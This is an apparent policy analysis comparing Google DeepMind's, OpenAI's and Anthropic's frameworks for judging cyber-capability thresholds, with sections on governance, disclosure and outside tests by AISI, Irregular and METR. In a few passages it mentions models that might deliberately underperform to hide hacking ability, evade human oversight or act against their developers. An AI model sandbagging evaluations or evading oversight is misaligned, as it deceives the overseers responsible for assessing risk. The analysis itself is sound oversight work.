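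If a model has not reached the CCL, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to "significant or severe" harm. This reasoning is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for hacking. Version 3.1 added a lower Tracked Capability Level for those weapons, which covers significant harm that falls short of severe, but did not add one for cyber. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, counts the new levels among the version's two main changes.

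| What Google finds | If the risk is cyber | If the risk is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached the alert threshold | A closer look and a response plan | A closer look and a response plan |
| It could add significant but not severe harm | No level applies, and Google deems the risk acceptable | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before outside release |
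| It could add severe harm | Safeguards, a review and a safety case before outside release | Safeguards, a review and a safety case before outside release |

A model could therefore help criminals do significant damage without reaching any cyber level. Google might still add safeguards, since most of its response plans include them, but it could formally accept the risk without them.

Google also treats doubt differently across risks. A model reaches one of its new levels, for models that might evade human oversight, when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. The cyber CCL, however, applies to a model that "provides" sufficient uplift, and Google does not specify what happens if its assessors can't tell. Its cyber rules therefore have no obvious equivalent to OpenAI's August verdict that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

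### Moving the alert threshold

If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is "distant" from the CCL, its response plan may include updating the alert threshold. In practice this means raising it, because the model has already passed the old one. Google can also adjust alert thresholds when AI is progressing so fast that the safety buffer, the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL, is no longer adequate, which would normally mean lowering them.

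A simplified calculation shows how the two adjustments interact. Suppose that the CCL corresponds to a score *C* on some test, that new models gain *r* points a month, and that the next full assessment is *t* months away. To give warning in time, the alert threshold can be no higher than

*C* − *r* × *t*.

As a made-up example, if a model reaches the CCL at 80 points, scores rise by 5 points a month and assessments are four months apart, the alert threshold should be at most 60. A model then scores 65. Experts examine it and conclude that the test is easier than they had thought, so a model would need 95 points to reach the CCL. Google could then reasonably raise the alert threshold to 75.

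But if progress has meanwhile doubled to 10 points a month, the alert threshold should now be at most 55. That is lower than where it began, even though the CCL turned out to be further away. A model can be far below the CCL and still have a successor that reaches it before the next assessment. Raising the alert threshold is therefore sound only if Google also reconsiders the speed of progress.

Google's glossary describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, which makes the option of finding a model distant from the CCL look stranger than it does in the main text. If the gap is marginal, a model that crosses the alert threshold should be close to the CCL. A finding that it is distant suggests that Google put the alert threshold in the wrong place or that the test measured the wrong thing. Both mistakes are easy to make, since even the experts in SaferAI's pilot study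 disagreed widely about what success at hacking challenges meant for a real attack.

The reason for the change therefore matters. If Google finds that the model had seen the answers in training, or that the challenges left out defences that real companies use, it has learned something about the test and should correct the alert threshold. Raising the threshold simply because a model passed and did not seem dangerous is less convincing. The framework sets no limit on how often Google may raise an alert threshold, so Google could repeat that reasoning with each new model. Because the CCL has no score attached, the experts' idea of what counts as "distant" could drift upwards too.

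Raising the alert threshold does not change the CCL, and the next new frontier model still needs a full assessment before general release. But Google would no longer look more closely at a model that scores between the old threshold and the new one. This could delay a verdict on a model that had reached the CCL, if the new threshold was too high and the tests missed some of what the model could do. Google could reduce that risk by setting the new threshold before it tests the next model, and by writing down what result would persuade it that a model was no longer far from the CCL.

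### What the wording leaves to judgment

In a note on how it decides whether risk is acceptable, Google writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. This is a fair description of the field, and a company that claimed to have an objective method would be harder to believe. But outsiders can't tell from the note which parts of a given verdict were subjective, or how different the verdict would have been with other assessors.

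The cyber CCL gives assessors little guidance. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't say how much uplift is sufficient, or who must receive it. For chemical and biological weapons, it specifies help to "low to medium resourced actors" in reference scenarios, but the cyber CCL has neither a type of attacker nor a reference scenario. The type of attacker matters because a model that turns an amateur into a competent hacker may add almost nothing to the work of a state intelligence agency. Uplift could also mean that more people can carry out a difficult attack, or that the same people can carry out many more of them.

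Google does not define "severe scale" in deaths or dollars, whereas OpenAI gives figures for both. Google also refers to *expected* harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by its damage, so very different models could qualify. A 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe and a near-certain $1 billion loss both have an expected cost of about $1 billion. It is unclear whether the expected harm must be severe or whether a small chance of severe harm is enough.

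The wording used to be more specific. In version 1.0, published in May 2024, Google described one of its cyber levels as the ability to enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. In version 2.0, in February 2025, Google DeepMind changed the description to providing significant help that cuts the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The current version doesn't mention amateurs or a tenfold cost reduction.

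The cost criterion was hard to meet. If writing malware makes up 30% of the cost of an attack, a model that does it for nothing lowers the total by only 30%. To make the whole attack ten times cheaper, the model has to remove 90% of the cost, which means helping with almost every expensive step. Assessors would still have disagreed about the size of each step, but they would have known what to calculate. However, cheaper attacks don't necessarily cause more harm, since attackers may be short of something other than money, and defenders may respond. The current wording refers to harm directly, but is much harder to apply.

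Google still uses cost as evidence. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes cyber risk modelling that considers how far a model reduces the cost of high-impact attacks. But because the framework gives no figure for this reduction, a large one is no longer enough to decide the verdict.

The note on subjectivity also calls for safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Google can reasonably consider that balance when it chooses safeguards, because strict ones burden users. That balance should not influence the finding about capability, because the burden of restricting a model doesn't change how much the model can help an attacker. But the framework doesn't require different people to judge capability and choose safeguards. Since a finding that a model has reached the CCL brings obligations, an assessor who thinks them excessive has a reason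 to call the model "distant".

### Who decides

Before Google releases a model that has reached the CCL, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. The same function reviews important changes to a safety case after release. Google doesn't name who makes these decisions, whereas OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to its chief executive or a delegate, and Anthropic's gives it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

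Google describes its governance structure in a three-sentence paragraph, which it lists among the additions in version 3.1. Google calls the structure "well-established and comprehensive", states that it has clearly allocated responsibility for risk "across all levels of the organization", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a problem. The paragraph does not identify the governance function or explain what happens if the safety and legal reviewers disagree.

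The unnamed governance function decides only whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google doesn't specify in the framework who first decides whether the model has reached the CCL, writing only that "we" assess the model. Because a finding that the model hasn't reached the CCL automatically makes the risk acceptable, whoever makes that finding may settle the matter before the governance function has anything to review.

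Under the earlier version 2.0 of its framework, Google planned to have response plans reviewed and approved by bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council. These were examples, so no particular council was guaranteed to see a given plan, but someone beyond the testing team had to approve what Google did after an alert. Version 3.1 has no such requirement for response plans, although Google may use a response plan to raise the alert threshold.

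At least one of these councils still appears in Google's public material. A policy page about AI agents and robots credits the Responsibility and Safety Council with helping to shape Google's approach to robotics. The council may well review cyber verdicts too, but the framework no longer gives outsiders a reason to expect it. Leaving out committee names has a practical advantage, because large companies reorganise often and the names soon go out of date. Google could avoid that problem by naming a role, as Anthropic does, or by identifying the responsible body in each model's safety report.

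Dragan and Popa (2026) wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's public account of the safety work on a model it launched in the autumn of 2026. Writing the account does not mean that they accepted the risk on Google's behalf.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google found that two earlier models had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. They were Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it judged in February 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, treats the alert as a sign that the newer model was better at hacking than its predecessor. It may have been, but the alert alone can't show this, because the predecessor had reached the threshold too.

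*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was giving Argon first to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. This is relevant to the CCL because an attack on many hospitals at once could be very harmful. But to count the finding as uplift, assessors would need to know whether Argon could also exploit the flaw, and how likely attackers were to find it without AI.

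The restricted launch doesn't show whether Argon reached the cyber CCL, because Google can restrict a model that is below the CCL as part of a response plan, and it can release one that has reached the CCL to the general public if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Google's assessment is in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose seven pages on cybersecurity cover threat models, the comparison with the CCL, elicitation, outside testing and conclusions. The comparison takes up about two of those pages. The equivalent part takes about five for chemical and biological weapons and eleven for harmful manipulation, a risk for which Google still calls its CCL exploratory. The short cyber section limits how much of its reasoning Google can include, though length is a poor measure of rigour.

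Google assesses Argon's cyber safeguards in a different part of the report, with one set of tests for how much harmful use they cover and another for how well they resist jailbreaks. This separation makes it harder to mistake a high refusal rate for a lack of ability. The report has a heading on deliberate underperformance in its section on chemical and biological risks but none under cybersecurity, where the problem is just as relevant because a model that hides its hacking ability could stay below the alert threshold.

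Google dated Argon's model card 13 October, about two weeks after the first defenders got access. The framework permits this order because Google may skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release if the governance function accepts the remaining risk, even when the model has reached a CCL. The dates don't show that Google used this exemption, and giving defenders a head start is sensible. But these defenders received a version without the usual guardrails, so refusals could not have reduced the risk much. Google would have had to rely mainly on choosing the right people and monitoring their use of the model.

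Newer Gemini 4 models include Carbon, covered on 28 October in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), and Neon, announced on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, which has entries up to 5 November, includes Argon but not Carbon. Google may have assessed Carbon without adding a card to the list. It might also have treated Carbon as a version of Argon, since the framework counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. In that case, Carbon would have needed a new cyber assessment only if Google believed Carbon's improvements could undermine the case it had already made for Argon.

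## What is written down, and how much of the reasoning is published?

None of the three companies promises to publish a record of its assessments. Such a record from Google would show whether it had tested Carbon separately for cyber risk. The companies have different rules about what staff must write down and how much of it outsiders can see.

### What each company must record and publish

OpenAI has the clearest duty to keep a record of a capability determination. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to document the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), including the Capabilities Report, and the group's "decision and reasoning". The framework doesn't specify how detailed the reasoning must be or how long OpenAI must keep it. It also doesn't require an internal record of the chief executive's reasons, although the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

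For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category, its reasons for deploying the model and any other context that was decisive. The list omits the reasons for the capability determination, so OpenAI could explain the release of a Critical model by describing its safeguards and say little about why it judged the model Critical. The framework probably did not require OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, because the model was still unreleased. OpenAI deserves credit for making that announcement within a day.

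OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, for example to protect safety or intellectual property, and it doesn't have to mark where it has done so. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report. It says that the full report is withheld because it contains details that could help attackers, and that the SAG and company leadership relied on it when they judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI gives no such explanation for the capabilities section, although its framework also requires a Capabilities Report for Astra.

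Anthropic promises to publish more of its reasoning. In each Risk Report, it must explain how it chose which threats to assess, present its evidence, analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review certain decisions it has made since the last report to use models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable given new information. Neither OpenAI nor Google promises in its framework to publish such a review. But Anthropic's duties cover cyber only if it chooses to include cyber among the threats it assesses.

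Anthropic's rules on redaction are also stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason. The policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds, though Anthropic may use others. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and other staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, the policy promised both groups the full report. Anthropic changed this because it was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Employees who receive the full report can object if the public version is misleading, but the policy doesn't explain how Anthropic selects them.

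Anthropic sensibly defines a report as "significantly redacted" if the cuts prevent outside readers from properly judging whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. Anthropic must send such a report to an outside reviewer, who sees nearly everything and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. This requirement applies only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Heavy redactions in a discussion of hacking would not trigger a review by themselves, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for one.

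Google makes the weakest promise. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities where this would help make advanced AI safer. Google itself judges whether each condition holds. If it decides that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, it need not tell anyone outside the company that the model reached the CCL. The framework contains no promise to publish a capability determination.

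Google's framework also requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches the CCL, but it requires no written argument for a finding that a model has not reached it. That finding deserves at least as much explanation, because it allows Google to release the model without any of the required safeguards. Google presumably keeps some notes, since it refers to a "record of adherence to the framework" that it may consult in its yearly review. But the results of that review go to corporate governance bodies, and Google does not commit to publishing them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section "thin" and notes that v3.1 was the first version Google released without a press release.

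Google publishes more than its framework requires, including the reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. These reports are useful to readers, but readers can't cite the framework to demand a similar report for the next model or to object if that report leaves something out.

### Could a reader reconstruct the verdict?

A good published account would let an informed reader use the evidence to either reach the same verdict or see exactly where they disagree. To do so, the reader needs to know who decided and when, what evidence they had, which scores they had set in advance as warning signs, and how much weight they gave to expert opinion. The reader also needs to know how confident the decision-makers were, whether anyone disagreed, and what would have changed the verdict.

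OpenAI's first Critical verdict is a good case for this test. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its policy produces no equivalent verdict, and Google's framework leaves publication to Google's discretion. The table therefore compares what OpenAI published about Astra with what the other two companies' policies require them to publish, though their individual reports may contain more.

| What the reader needs | OpenAI's account of Astra | Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports | Google's framework |
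|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | "We" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named |
| When they decided | Only the announcement date | No decision date, but the report covers models as of a date at most 30 days before publication | No promise |
| All the evidence | Six automated benchmarks, three sets of outside tests, and two of "several" expert-led tests | Evaluation results for each model covered, and other evidence "as appropriate" | May go to governments in some cases |
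| Score set in advance | None given for cyber | None required | Alert thresholds exist, but Google need not publish them |
| Weight of expert opinion | Not given | Not required | No promise |
| Confidence | "We believe" and "we determined" | Not required | No promise |
| Dissent | None reported | Internal feedback goes to the board and the Trust, but Anthropic need not publish it | No promise |
| What would have changed the answer | Not given | Not required | No promise |

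OpenAI did not say when it reached its verdict, though it did give a date for its earlier, less certain one. The missing date matters because OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it announced the verdict. If it had already reached that verdict internally, the halt clause applied to the restart, however the clause is read.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Amelia Glaese presented it to reporters, according to Axios, but that doesn't show she made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG most likely made the finding and leadership agreed. OpenAI did not confirm this, although it did so for the safeguards in one sentence.

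OpenAI doesn't describe the expert-led tests, and its list of evidence has at least one other gap. In a passage about monitoring, OpenAI mentions that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing when the AI Security Institute ran the model on long simulated cyber tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how well Astra did on those tasks. The institute may have been studying something other than hacking ability, but readers can't tell whether there was a relevant result.

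Readers can't tell from OpenAI's wording how confident it was. In different parts of the same system card, it writes that Astra "meets" the threshold, that "we believe" it does, and that "we determined" that it does. These phrases could express different degrees of certainty or mean the same thing. It is also hard to tell how much weight OpenAI gave to expert opinion. It "combined" benchmarks with assessments by its own experts, but it doesn't report how many experts it used or whether the benchmarks alone would have led to the same verdict.

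OpenAI is much more open about problems with its tests. It gives the identifiers of the two software flaws involved when Astra apparently recalled an exploit from memory. It also explains that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added a second check and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. The card's change log records, among other things, a correction to some health scores after OpenAI found a mistake in its test set-up. These details help readers judge how far to trust each number, but they don't explain how OpenAI got from the numbers to "Critical".

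In the headings of the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI describes its biology and AI self-improvement evaluations as "used to assess" the thresholds, but its cyber evaluations as "used to inform the assessment". This suggests that the cyber tests have a less direct role in the verdict, though the difference may be only one of style.

### The biology verdict is easier to check

OpenAI documents its biology verdict on Astra much better in the same system card. It ran four tests for the High threshold, which concerns helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons. For each test, it gives the indicative threshold, explains its origin, and reports Astra's score with and without counting refusals as successes. For example, the virology test's threshold is based on a study of 36 experts and approximates the 80th-percentile expert's score.

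| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge of weapons production | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution because three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds. Readers can check this and see how the result changes under other assumptions. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra passes only two tests. OpenAI suspects that the last two tests in the table have become saturated, and without them Astra passes one and fails one. OpenAI doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass to count as High, so the final decision still requires judgment. But a reader who disagrees can object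 to the refusal adjustment or to a particular test, which is hardly possible with the cyber verdict.

In the biology section, OpenAI also writes that further laboratory studies, which measure how much the model helps people with real experiments, may change its conclusion. For the Critical biology threshold, it ran another four tests, and Astra fell short on all of them. OpenAI calls the tests' thresholds preliminary and says it consulted 14 outside experts when setting at least three of them.

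OpenAI is willing to publish warning scores for biological weapons, where a mistake could kill more people than most cyberattacks would, so it is hard to argue that similar scores for hacking would be too dangerous to publish. More plausibly, OpenAI had no useful ones. The framework requires an indicative threshold for every automated test, but OpenAI had recently replaced its main cyber tests, and the verdict on Astra depended heavily on open-ended attacks that don't produce a simple score.

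OpenAI could still set a standard for such attacks in advance. For instance, it could count a model as Critical if the model breaks into three of five named targets within 72 hours without expert help. The company could keep the names private until the test was over. Such a standard would be somewhat arbitrary, and the SAG could depart from it, but would then have to explain why.

### What has to stay secret

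The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help attackers, which is why OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into.

But this reason weakens once the maintainers have released a fix and most users have installed it. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires the company to revisit a redaction after the danger has passed, so a detail that only needed to be withheld for a few months could stay secret indefinitely.

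OpenAI could publish a cryptographic hash of its full report on the browser attack immediately, while withholding the report itself until the patches were widely installed. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character in the file produces a different string. Once the report was published, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that OpenAI had not edited the report in the meantime, for instance after learning what critics had focused on. The hash would not prove that the report was accurate.

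Companies also have good reason to keep some test tasks private, so that later models don't learn the solutions in training. This justifies withholding the tasks, but not the scores, the thresholds or the number of targets attempted. OpenAI could report that Astra succeeded against, say, two of three hardened targets without identifying any of them.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding the reasoning behind a verdict. Competitors could learn something from a company's training methods or testing tools, but not much from the date of a decision or the names of the people who made it. OpenAI has already published details that seem more useful to a competitor, such as that Astra worked with up to 64 subagents and needed 29 hours for its first successful browser attack.

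If a company publishes dissent, members of its advisory group may speak less freely because they expect to see their objections in the news, and the chair may try to avoid formal disagreement altogether. The company could reduce this problem by publishing the strongest argument against the verdict without naming the person who made it. Anthropic already has some of this material in the internal feedback on each draft Risk Report.

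A stated level of confidence could also mislead, because experts disagree so widely about cyber risk that "85%" might look like a measurement when it is closer to a guess. Still, a company could give a range or say whether it considers the verdict a close call. Readers could then see whether close calls tended to be overturned when someone tested the same model more thoroughly.

The most useful missing item might be an account of what result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. For example, OpenAI could say whether it would still have called Astra Critical if the model had broken into only the less protected copy of the browser and not the official release. That would tell readers a lot about what OpenAI means by "hardened" without helping an attacker.

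A company could cover most of this in a few sentences, such as this invented example: "The advisory group reached this finding on 12 May. We think it is 80–90% likely that the model meets the threshold. Two members disagreed because the model had attacked only two kinds of software. We would have reached the opposite finding if the model had failed against the official releases."

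## Can outside testers check the call?

An outsider with access to the model can try the attacks directly, which partly compensates when the company publishes little explanation. But companies use "external" for very different arrangements. An outsider may advise the company, test the model, review the company's written argument, or hold a veto over the decision. A company can ignore private advice without anyone noticing. A published test result is harder to ignore, but the company still decides whether the result meets the threshold. A reviewer of the argument can challenge that decision, but only an outsider with a veto can overrule the company.

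### What the frameworks promise

| Outside role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The Safety Advisory Group may seek independent expert opinions | Anthropic "will usually" ask trusted outsiders to comment on a draft Risk Report | External experts take part "as needed" |
| Tests of the model | If OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible" | Risk Reports include outside evaluations "as appropriate" | External experts take part "as needed" |
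| Review of the argument | No commitment | Required in one narrow case, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | No commitment |
| Veto | None | None for outsiders | None |

OpenAI promises outside tests only under two conditions, and it judges whether both are met. One is that testing is feasible, which depends partly on the release schedule, so OpenAI can make outside testing infeasible by rushing a release. OpenAI has also had outsiders look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, but that tests the model's safeguards, not its hacking ability.

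Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI also planned to set up a Frontier Risk Council, a standing group of experienced cyber defenders who would advise its staff and work closely with them. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework predates this plan and gives the council no role in capability determinations.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement for the industry as a whole is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It has not given any third party that power over its own models.

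### The UK institute's hardest range

The strongest outside evidence on a cyber verdict comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its tests of two Astra models on 1 December 2026. AISI tested them on Zero Energy, a new cyber range that imitates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

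AISI's previous milestone was a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted attack route. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Without a planted route, a failed attack is hard to interpret until some model has broken in, because the network might simply be secure.

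| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it was faster.

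Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But twelve attacks on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks than one attack on each of twelve networks would be.

AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This matters for the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about "novel strategies" against hardened targets, because the company's own evidence in September was weaker there than on zero-day exploits.

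### What the range left out

No security team was watching the network, so Zero Energy did not test evasion. Defenders would have 15 hours to notice a real intruder who took that long. The security firm Irregular had found GPT-6 Astra only one percentage point better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion. In an earlier account of its ranges, AISI acknowledged that they also lacked defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy's network was also smaller than a typical company's.

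AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models access to some internal resources it had meant to keep off limits. Neither Astra model obtained login credentials this way, but the error makes it less certain that they would have succeeded from the planned starting point. The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided Sol had the same extra access.

The models' cyber safeguards were also off, so the results are about ability and not about public use.

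### A confirmation three months late

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI reached this conclusion exactly three months after OpenAI announced its verdict and almost three months after OpenAI began releasing the model. If AISI had reached the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have relaxed its safeguards, but it could not have undone the use that had already taken place.

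The timing was better for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, so OpenAI could have learned the results before it released the model on 17 November. The results became public two weeks after the release.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. A realistic range takes months to build, so testers have to start before they know how capable the next models will be. Zero Energy was too easy for both Astra models the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Testers can still use it to compare the models' speed and cost, but both models now succeed every time, so a more capable successor could not get a higher success rate.

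Outside confirmation is also less useful when a company rates its model Critical than when it rates it below Critical. A Critical rating brings extra obligations, so a company has little reason to exaggerate, although a reputation for powerful models may attract customers. Rating a dangerous model too low is the more worrying mistake. AISI's tests offer some reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, because it failed every attempt. But AISI did not test GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rated below Critical in September and which is probably a closer case. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, but for now the range provides no comparable check on Claude or Gemini.

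### Private testers and the US government

The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, does not appear to have published a view on whether either Astra model is Critical, or on any of Anthropic's or Google's judgments about cyber capability. If it has tested these models privately, its advice may have helped the companies, but the public cannot use unpublished results to check their verdicts.

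Of the results private testers have published, Irregular's fits least well with OpenAI's verdict. Its suite of 226 challenges uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following success rates.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
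| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they are not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite challenges do seem harder, though. Astra failed all seven, and the chance of that would have been about 3% if they had been only as difficult for it as the Hard ones.

Irregular concludes that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one test, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would also have needed to escape the sandbox. OpenAI reported that its own experts had watched Astra complete such an escape against an official browser release.

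Irregular does not say whether it thinks Astra is Critical, so this is not quite an open disagreement. AISI's later result does not settle the matter either, because Irregular attacked individual products while AISI attacked a whole network.

### When Anthropic must accept an outside review

A test can't show whether a company reasoned well from its evidence. Someone has to read the full argument to judge that. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has a formal rule for such reviews. Anthropic requires a review only when a Risk Report is both heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

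Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of a whole report or of particular sections, which may be public or private, and approve the reviewers. This check is useful but not fully independent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's share offering documents, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

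Under the formal procedure, reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and say where they disagree. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not committed to this.

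### Did the November statement trigger a review?

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the automated research threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold. The threshold can be met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

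The statement does not appear to have triggered a mandatory review. The rule applies to a Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any particular model is past it. Its latest known Risk Report, from August, also came before the statement.

The policy's table of thresholds suggests a broader rule. It lists what Anthropic plans to do once it meets this threshold, including publishing Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested expert. The passage does not mention redactions or require a particular model to have crossed the threshold. However, a footnote describes that column of the table as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, which favours the narrower rule. On that reading, Anthropic can meet its most serious threshold without having to get an external review, as long as it attributes the finding to future models.

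Anthropic's next Risk Report should show which reading the company accepts. Anthropic published the last one on 14 August and promises a new one every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. In the prospectus, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow.

Even a full review might include little about hacking. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page document built around four threat models, none of which was general cyber misuse. A reviewer would see evidence about hacking only where it bears on one of the four, such as misalignment. The Trust can ask for a review of a section only if Anthropic has written it. A reviewer could still object publicly to the omission, since Anthropic allows reviewers to raise concerns about its conduct.

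### What a review can uncover

The evaluator METR has shown how much a reviewer with inside access can add, though not yet on a cyber verdict. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that leading indicators showed AI progress speeding up by "less than a factor of 2", which could mean 1.2 or 1.9. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, just below the doubling that the threshold requires. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

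METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, but a reader of the public report could not have known how close the call was.

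METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also criticised Anthropic's previous Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This criticism concerns Anthropic's reasoning, and further testing would not have produced it.

OpenAI and Google have accepted this kind of scrutiny too, but only in a pilot that also included Anthropic and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which examined the danger that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Reviewers of a cyber verdict could similarly ask OpenAI how it got from two hardened targets to "many", or ask Google how far a model was from its Critical Capability Level.

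### How independent are the testers?

All of these outside testers depend on the companies for access. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without safeguards only because OpenAI gave it that access. A tester who bought ordinary access would mostly be measuring refusals. A developer unhappy with a tester's conclusions could offer less access next time, and none of the three frameworks guarantees access to any particular tester.

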